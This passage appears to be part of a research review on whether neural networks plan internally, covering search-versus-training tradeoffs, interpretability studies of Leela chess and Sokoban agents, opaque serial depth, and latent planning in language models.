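In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can replace search in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes, saved copies throughout training, and tested them with search trees ranging from one position to 512. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training computation reduced the run-time computation needed for the same strength to about one-fifteenth. This relationship held down to a tree of one position, where the network chooses the move without search.

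Suppose a player uses 225 units of computation per move. An equally strong player would need 15 units with ten times the training, and one unit with a hundred times the training. If the original training took T units and the original player uses c_s per move, ten times the training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of c_s per move. The earlier break-even formula then shows that the extra training saves as much computation as it added after about 9.6 · T/c_s moves. If the original training took as much computation as a billion of the original player's moves, that would be about 9.6 billion moves.

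Jones was surprised that training and run-time computation could be traded at a nearly even rate, because he had expected the same gain in strength to take much less computation at run time. His explanation, like Hubinger and colleagues' case for search, is that training has to spread its computation over every position that might come up. He also found no sudden jumps in strength as training increased. That fits the view that networks gradually accumulate rules, but a jump in one skill might not show up in an overall rating.

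It isn't known whether the same rate holds in larger games. Jones's best players matched a program that plays perfectly on that board, but no chess network can match perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these results do not test how training computation trades off against search.

More search cannot always make up for a weaker network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tested a much smaller network distilled from its main one. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the main network reached about 3,114 with only 10,000. Each search takes less computation with the small network, so this comparison does not control for total computation.

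### Search during training and search during play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured where search helps most. They trained versions of MuZero, which searches with a learned model, on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full version of MuZero gets 100.

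| Where MuZero used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step predictions for learning only) | 46.7 |
| To compute the targets the policy learned from | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes, and in play after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, and the trained policy could usually act alone with little loss. Only nine-by-nine Go and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum, gained strongly from search during play. Sokoban gained little, even though it seems to require planning.

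More search sometimes lowered scores. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 per action, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal version's, possibly because errors in the learned model built up over longer predictions. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator removed that source of error but raised the median by only about 2 points.

In Sokoban, a simple search that tried all five actions and took the one with the highest value did much worse than the policy alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function was unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes, so a search that ignores the policy is exposed to those errors.

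They also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, using a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. After training on a few mazes, the agent did somewhat better in new ones if it searched with an exact simulator, but its score levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would achieve. A search that depends on a learned policy and value function can therefore fail in new situations even when its model is perfect.

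Search during play clearly mattered in only two of the eight tasks, yet it adds hundreds of Elo points in chess. The opponent is probably part of the reason. A small error in Ms. Pacman loses a few points, while a single tactical error in chess can lose the game if the opponent spots it. Elo ratings also magnify small differences in move quality, because they count only wins, draws and losses. Go, the only two-player game among the eight tasks, was one of the two where search clearly mattered.

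A network can therefore play at expert level without running a tree search for each move, provided that enough search went into its training. All the strong chess and Go networks described here learned from the output of a search, so their strength is not evidence that a network could become as strong without one. Their play also doesn't show how they find moves during the forward pass. A network might play the same first move of a mate in four whether it recognizes the pattern or its layers work through some of the moves that follow.

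## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out whether it looks ahead. They have done this most thoroughly for the policy network of the chess engine Leela and for a much smaller network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both networks represent future moves, and these representations influence the current move.

### Reading activations and changing them

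During a forward pass, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which later layers take as input. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers will represent, so researchers have to work that out after training.

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. A researcher records the activations in thousands of positions, along with a fact about each position, such as where the player will move next turn. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the fact from the activations. The probe might succeed by working out the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw board or on the activations of a network with random parameters. If the probe does much better on the trained network's activations, those activations contain the information in an accessible form.

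The network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, activations that encode an exposed king would help a probe predict checks, even if the network never represents a future check. To show that a network uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Researchers can intervene in a network's computation in several ways. *Ablation* removes part of the computation, usually by setting some numbers to zero. *Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction. *Activation patching* replaces some activations with those from a slightly different input. In the earlier back-rank position, rook to e8 is checkmate, but it loses the rook if Black has a knight on c7. A researcher could run a network on both positions, then rerun it on the one without the knight, replacing the activations for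 a single square with those from the position with the knight. If the probability of rook to e8 drops, those activations carried information about whether the move works.

Researchers often measure such effects in *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to a move. Reducing the log odds by 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

Probes and interventions can give very different results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way the agent would walk from each square and another to predict which way it would push boxes. The probes scored 72 and 86 out of 100 respectively on F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. But when the researchers changed the activations to alter each probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match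 in only 7 per cent of cases for walking, compared with 49 per cent for boxes.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, running without tree search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and its final score for a move depends only on the activations at the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent future moves in the activations at the squares those moves involve.

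The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded any in which a much weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent, because if Leela misses the solution, researchers don't know which line of play to look for inside it. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly predictable, which left about 22,500.

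In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect whether it plays the knight move.

For the patching experiments, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but barely affected the weaker network, to target facts that simple rules would miss. They then patched one square in one layer at a time. Patching had the largest effect at the changed square in the early layers, at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) in the middle layers, and at the destination of the player's first move in the late layers.

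At layer 10, patching the second move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed one and the two destinations averaged only 0.55.

Information moves between squares through *attention heads*, which are parts of a layer. Each head uses a weight for each pair of squares to set how much information one square receives from the other. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the player's second move back to the destination of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that pair of squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights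 to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there. When they blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the second move's destination, log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

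A probe given the destination of the first move identified the destination of the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random parameters.

Together, these results show that the network represents a move two half-moves ahead and uses it to choose its current move, but not how often it does so. Jenner and colleagues selected 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles because they were likely to require look-ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47 per cent in the original set, and the effects were weaker in the remaining 17 per cent.

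The experiments followed one line of play per puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines. A network could pass all these tests by recognizing a promising first move and filling in the continuation that makes it work.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found signs of the player's third move and weak signs of the fourth, which is six half-moves after the first. The probe's accuracy declined with distance. It was low for the fourth move, but still better than on a random network.

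The head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from the third move. It responds when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just landed and the player's next move goes elsewhere. Cruz found that it does so whether this pattern comes at the start of a line or later, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each depth. The mechanism is specialized, though. The head plays a weaker role in other patterns, and a different head is more active in lines that don't end in checkmate.

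Probes could partly decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's squares. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly. A tree search, by contrast, would examine the opponent's options explicitly.

To test whether Leela represents more than one line of play at once, Cruz collected 609 positions in which it gave about half its probability to each of two moves, A and B. Patching the destination of the player's second move in the line starting with B often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the A line likewise favored B. The layer-12 head seemed to carry information back within each line separately. So Leela can represent the continuations of both moves in the same forward pass.

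It is less clear that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability, even if the network calculated the two scores independently. Cruz says he cannot definitively tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also suggests that Leela works on candidate moves in parallel. It breaks the activations of a newer Leela network into simpler components, called features, and identifies up to 100 that most affect each move's probability. The top two moves in a position shared only about 7 per cent of their combined features, and this overlap fell to 1.6 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than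 features for the rival move.

Leela appears to build support for several moves mostly separately, then compare their scores at the output. This comparison does not show explicit search, because any policy network compares scores at its output, even one that runs on simple rules. Explicit search would require each score to come from a prediction of where the move leads. Leela's scores depend partly on later moves, but these experiments did not identify a value for the position at the end of each line.

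### When later layers override the solution

Leela can find the right move through internal look-ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the correct move was Leela's top choice in a middle layer but not at the output. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, using the *logit lens*, which shows what move a network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing.

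The researchers first made a chess player for each layer and had the players compete in a tournament. The network's layers are numbered 0 to 14, and each player in this table uses only the layers listed.

| Layers used | Elo | Layers used | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 | 0–7 | 1028 |
| 0 | 609 | 0–8 | 1030 |
| 0–1 | 655 | 0–9 | 1055 |
| 0–2 | 730 | 0–10 | 1082 |
| 0–3 | 832 | 0–11 | 1117 |
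| 0–4 | 908 | 0–12 | 1356 |
| 0–5 | 993 | 0–13 | 1670 |
| 0–6 | 997 | All | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds 598 Elo points, so the full network should score about 97 per cent against a version without that layer. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed across layers from a queen move to simple captures, then to checks, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice.

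In other puzzles, the final layers made the choice worse. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the full network did not. They kept only puzzles that the network could finish correctly once given the first move. About 46 per cent of the puzzles ended in checkmate, roughly half of those in two moves.

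The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. Patching the destination of the player's second move and removing the single weight in layer 12 both still had unusually large effects. A probe could identify that destination with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The network had therefore represented the winning line, and that line still raised the probability of the correct move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

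In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first just before its final feed-forward step. That step processes each square separately and cannot trace a line of play from square to square, so it is unlikely to have rejected the move by looking further ahead.

In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured how each layer's preferred moves changed features of the position such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers put more weight on safety and less on attack.

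They tested whether the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats caused the override. Using ordinary positions, they found the direction in layer 13's activations that strengthened this preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, it fixed 519 puzzles and spoiled 129, while pushing in random directions helped much less.

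This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but that preference may not account for the whole 71.7 per cent. With the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. So the steering does more than protect solutions the network has already found, perhaps because bolder play helps on puzzles in general.

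*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar case in the newer network, which assigned a probability of only 29 per cent to a checkmate in one move and preferred a pawn capture. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had no part in the mate, raised the probability to 92 per cent. Suppressing the feature that detects that pawn had almost the same effect. The study attributes the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

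The training objective does not explain the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that supplies the policy's training targets on these puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned from targets that strongly favoured the right move. A preference for safety probably helps in most games but leads to the wrong move in unusual positions. Such a preference can create an amortization gap even when the network has computed the right answer.

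In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A program that generated both positions and compared their estimates would therefore almost always have picked the correct move. The policy network did not reliably perform even that one-step search inside its forward pass. It follows promising lines a few moves ahead, but the result is only one influence on the score, and rules of thumb can outweigh it.

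### A Sokoban player trained without a planner

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play levels with four boxes, using only rewards. They did not give it the rules, a model of the game or a search procedure.

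Their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The best version has three layers and runs them three times before each move, so each decision uses nine layers of serial computation. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels.

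Guez and colleagues said the agent behaved like a planner because it coped with new levels, learned from fairly little data and improved with extra computation time. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour, not mechanism. But an ordinary network without recurrence solved 96 per cent of the levels, so a high success rate doesn't show how an agent finds its moves.

Bush and colleagues required a planner to form plans, evaluate them and act on them, and they looked for all three in a DRC agent they trained. Their probes used the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, and the predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

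When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps, these routes predicted its later behavior more accurately. Routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, as in a *bidirectional search*. In some levels, the agent first represented a direct route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. This evidence came from inspecting examples, so it did not establish which algorithm the agent used.

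The intervention tests were more decisive. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and also added a direction pointing into the long route. If the agent uses these representations as its plan, it should take the long route and still solve the level.

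| Layer changed | Agent takes the longer path | Agent pushes the box the longer way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random directions of similar size gave success rates between 4 and 34 per cent. The agent's representations therefore guide whole sequences of actions, although the levels were simple ones that Bush and colleagues had built for the test.

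Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC agent on hard levels from the standard collection, which a greedy player cannot solve. Once the agent had played the first few moves and formed a plan, their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps ahead. For comparison, half of the ordinary training levels can be solved in 30 steps or fewer. They could also make the agent push a box in at least one new direction in 82 per cent of cases, excluding pushes that would obviously have got the box stuck.

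### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. They called this *pacing* and suspected that the agent had learned it because it gives the network more time to compute before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

Finishing a level earns 10 points. A four-step circle lowers the score by 0.4, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points, ignoring the smaller rewards for placing boxes.

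Several tests support the explanation. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete. Plans at the start of a circle were worse than plans at other steps at the same stage (an F1 score of 51 instead of 68), and they improved about 60 per cent faster than those plans while the agent circled. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

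When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of steps of waiting, the agent followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents waited instead of walking in circles. Some circles seem to be accidental, since none of these changes removed all of them.

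Waiting six steps increased the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent by preventing hasty moves. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it had otherwise placed the first box about four steps too early. The agent spends time planning when its plan is poor, much as a rat pauses at a junction, although nobody programmed a rule for when to do so.

### How the agent builds its plan

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent forms its plans without explicit search. They had found plans that changed over time, but they had not found alternative plans represented at the same time, or a value assigned to each. The levels where extra thinking time helped most were also not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most states.

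*Pacing outside the box*, a post about the same research, nevertheless called the agent a mesa-optimizer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) greatly strengthened the evidence for that label by examining the network's parameters directly.

The agent's memory consists of 96 maps of the board, called channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them record planned movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the success rate fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41 per cent.

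The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. It marks possible movements on squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends each route a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The parameters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. When a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number there. This spreads back along the route and weakens it, which allows a different branch to grow.
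4. If two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step on a level where a route first runs into a dead end. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network stopped backing out and planned a route through the wall. To test the fourth step, they built a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared at first, but within a few moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

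This procedure generates alternatives and selects between them, so it does more than complete a single good line. Its scoring is less like that of a textbook search, because the strength of a route in the channels does not reflect its length, even though the agent loses points for each step. The network usually selects the shorter route because it finishes connecting that route sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by making the agent choose the longer of two routes.

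They still regard these strengths as similar to a learned value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it, and they conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. This conclusion is reasonable if Hubinger and colleagues' definition allows an objective as simple as connecting boxes to targets along unblocked routes. The agent doesn't seem to predict the total reward of each complete plan and choose the plan with the highest total, so it does not perform explicit search in the strictest sense.

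The method resembles the breadth-first search in the earlier maze example, but it starts from both ends, which roughly halves the number of serial steps. Sokoban suits this method well. Each push affects only neighbouring squares, the network applies the same parameters everywhere on the board, and the levels vary too much for it to memorize routes. Vendrov argued that training rarely produces search, but he made an exception for randomized mazes, which these levels resemble. In chess, by contrast, a bishop can affect a square on the far side of the board, and Leela's layers each run only once.

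The agent can apply its procedure to boards larger than any it trained on. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage, which only accepts boards of the original size, with one based on probes. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions than its training levels. On simple levels with one long zigzag path, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on larger ones, no matter how much computation time it had. In the follow-up, the researchers made the parameters that extend routes 40 per cent stronger, which kept longer routes stable, and the agent solved a level 40 squares wide.

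## How far language models can plan without writing anything down

The Sokoban agent keeps an unfinished plan in memory and continues working on it at every step, which an ordinary transformer can't do. A transformer produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through its layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. But a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A language model that has to answer immediately must therefore do all its planning in one forward pass.

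A language model can do much more work in parallel than in sequence during one forward pass. Each layer processes all the tokens in a 1,000-token prompt at once. But planning often requires sequential work, because a planner can't evaluate a move before it has evaluated the positions the move leads to.

### Circuit depth and opaque serial depth

Counting layers only roughly measures how much a network can compute in sequence, because layers differ in how much work they contain. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses *circuit depth*, a measure from the theory of computation. Depth counts only the gates on the longest path from input to output, unlike the size of Christiano's minimal circuits, which counts every gate. If every gate took one second and any number of gates could work at once, the depth would be the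 number of seconds needed to compute the answer.

In this version, a gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same outputs. Only circuits of reasonable size count, because an enormous look-up table could make a long computation look short.

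The small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
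| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, since a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds.

The same reasoning applies to a transformer. Let D be the number of activations the network keeps for each token, and T the number of tokens. Each layer adds up lists of about D numbers, which takes about log D rounds, and attention also adds up information from as many as T tokens, which takes about log T. With L layers, the depth is of the order of

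L · (log T + log D)

*Opaque serial depth* is the depth of the longest stretch of computation with no step people can read. If tokens count as readable, an ordinary language model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no precise test of what counts as readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes its own version of the measure as a proxy for how much serial thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

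Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, has a calculated depth of at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the prompt. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 steps to this bound, which reaches 11,662 at the longest prompt the model accepts. Adding parameters also has a limited effect. The bound for the 27B model is only about 2.6 times the bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, which has one billion parameters, because engineers make larger models wider as well as deeper.

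Each of these steps might only add two numbers, which is much less than a step of reasoning, and a network may need hundreds of them to look up one fact. In Vendrov's example of a network with 50 serial steps, a step is closer to a layer, which contains many of these smaller steps. The Gemma figure is also an upper bound, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps in one circuit that computes what Gemma computes, and a shallower circuit may exist. Even if none does, training may leave much of the available depth unused.

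### Why exact planning may not fit

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of planning under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that complexity theory suggests shallow circuits can't do this in general. They cite a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can be turned into a planning problem of this kind. If shallow circuits could solve every planning problem, they could solve all of those problems too, and most complexity theorists believe that some of them require long sequences of steps.

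Chance rules out the method that worked in the earlier maze, where a network could double the distance it had worked out in each round by joining two known routes at a halfway point. That method works because the shortest route from A to B is the same whatever the agent does after B. When actions have uncertain results, the agent can't choose which halfway point it will reach, so the best first half of the plan depends on how good each possible halfway point is. The agent can find that out only by planning the second half first. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that planning without chance can run very fast in parallel.

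Such results are asymptotic: they describe how the required depth grows as problems become larger without limit. They do not show that 11,662 steps are too few for any particular problem. They also concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and finding an approximate plan can take far fewer steps. Suppose rewards count for 10 per cent less with each step of delay. A planner can start with a rough estimate of every state's value and repeatedly update all the estimates in parallel, using those of the states that might come next. Each round cuts the largest error by at least 10 per cent, so 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1 per cent of its original size, however many states there are.

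That method needs room for every state, which no network has in chess or in ordinary life. But a network could plan approximately over the few states that matter, or learn rules that are usually right. The theory gives a reason to expect a limit but doesn't determine where it is, so researchers have looked for it in experiments.

### Finding the right branch of a star

A *star graph* has a centre and several branches of equal length. Suppose the centre is node 7 and the branches are 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. The prompt lists the nine links in random order, then names the centre, 7, and a target, 8. The model has to name the first node on the way to the target, which is 5. Nothing near the centre distinguishes 5 from 2 or 3, so a model that does not trace the links is right only a third of the time. The depth of the problem is the number of links from the centre to the target, here three.

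Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers trained to predict the next token failed completely at finding paths in star graphs, where several chains of nodes branch from a center. Their models learned a shortcut. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct text before it. Once that text includes the first node after the center, the model can find each later node by looking up one link in the graph's list of links. It can therefore predict most of the path without learning to plan the first step, which is the only hard one.

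Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got a much better result by controlling how far ahead the model had to look in training. They trained a tiny six-layer transformer on 883 million problems, with equal numbers for every distance from 1 to 20 steps, and it learned to choose the next node almost perfectly at every distance. A model trained instead on randomly generated graphs, in which distant targets are very rare, was 93 per cent accurate at four steps but only 26 per cent at five.

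Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the network did it. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges the sets of connected nodes, so the distance covered can double with each layer. This is close to the doubling method for the maze, and it explains how six layers can handle 20 steps. They found signs of this method in nearly all the problems they examined. But training succeeded less often on larger graphs, and using larger networks did not fix this.

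In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked whether a model could discover a method without easier problems to learn from. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth and required only the first node as the answer. They counted a model as reaching a depth if it beat chance for at least one branch count.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
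| Small transformer (8 layers) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on a large body of text. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before the B in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI. OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues gave it solved examples and switched off its hidden reasoning.

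Qwen3-32B is about 20,000 times as large as the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, but it reached only two steps further. Size helped much more with the number of branches than with depth. The small transformer could not handle ten branches even at depth three, while all the fine-tuned models could. The limit for GPT-4o is less certain because Xu and colleagues trained it on only 100 examples for each type of graph, compared with 2,000 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

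### What a network can represent and what training discovers

These limits mostly reflect what the models learned in training. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but did no better than chance with two or three. A network that can trace five links among five branches has enough layers to do so among two, so it must have failed to learn a method that it could have used.

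Training on problems of depth six, seven or eight never raised a model above chance. But some models trained on problems of depth five did better than chance on problems up to depth eight, so they had learned a method that could take more steps than their training problems required.

The small transformer discovered a method only for depth three, and giving it 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 did not help. Xu and colleagues then taught it to write out the steps and gradually removed the written steps during further training. It then solved problems of depth six with two branches perfectly, without writing anything. This form of distillation taught the network a procedure that training on answers alone had not found.

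This is probably because training on a single depth gives no partial credit. A network that traces three of six links still has to guess the branch, so it scores no better than one that traces none. Gradient descent works through small improvements, and here nothing short of a complete method improves on guessing. If the training set also includes easier problems, tracing one more link always solves a few more of them. Reachability, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, is therefore a constraint that the choice of training problems can remove.

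The way the models learned fits this explanation. They first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives chance accuracy. Some then jumped to near-perfect accuracy. The others stayed at chance on new graphs while they memorized the training graphs.

Ordinary text contains problems of many depths, which makes it easier to learn from than a set of star graphs that all have depth six. But long chains are probably rare in it, at least those whose intermediate steps aren't written out. In that respect it may resemble the random graphs from which Saparov and colleagues' network learned to search only four steps ahead.

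Models can also execute only a limited number of steps without writing them down. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on problems deeper than the ones it had learned from, and in 95 per cent of its errors it named a node on the correct branch that was not the first one. It had apparently started at the target, followed the links back towards the centre, and stopped too early. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write this procedure out, and these models solved problems of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates. The written steps gave the models more serial computation and also showed them the method, so this control does not separate the two effects.

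### Planning a rhyme

Star graphs are unlike anything people normally ask a language model to do, but writing rhyming verse also requires thinking ahead. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Lindsey's team gave the model a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line.

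Lindsey and colleagues found activations representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, which changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. They could also insert the representation of an unrelated word, such as "green", and make the line end with it. This was strong evidence that the model had selected the word in advance rather than looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. However, it came from a small number of examples in one model that outside researchers could not inspect.

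*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning in causal terms. A model is planning latently if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that suit it (*backward planning*).

The definition requires more than a successful probe because a probe can also predict output that takes no planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, a probe could predict the next numbers from its activations. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models for long lists of random heights. The models' activations predicted the numbers just ahead much better than more distant ones, and the predictions improved as the list grew longer. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan settling down,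 but the numbers might also have become easier to predict because the models had fallen into a pattern.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested a very short plan in Qwen3 models of five sizes. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant", and it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion, got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Of the two in between, the larger did better.

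The models contained features that represented the upcoming noun. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, models that had correctly written "an" became less likely to do so. When they multiplied the features by five, models that had failed to write "an" became much more likely to write it. These changes had almost no effect on "a", probably because it is the more common word and a model can produce it by default. Even the middle-sized models, which often failed, had part of this mechanism.

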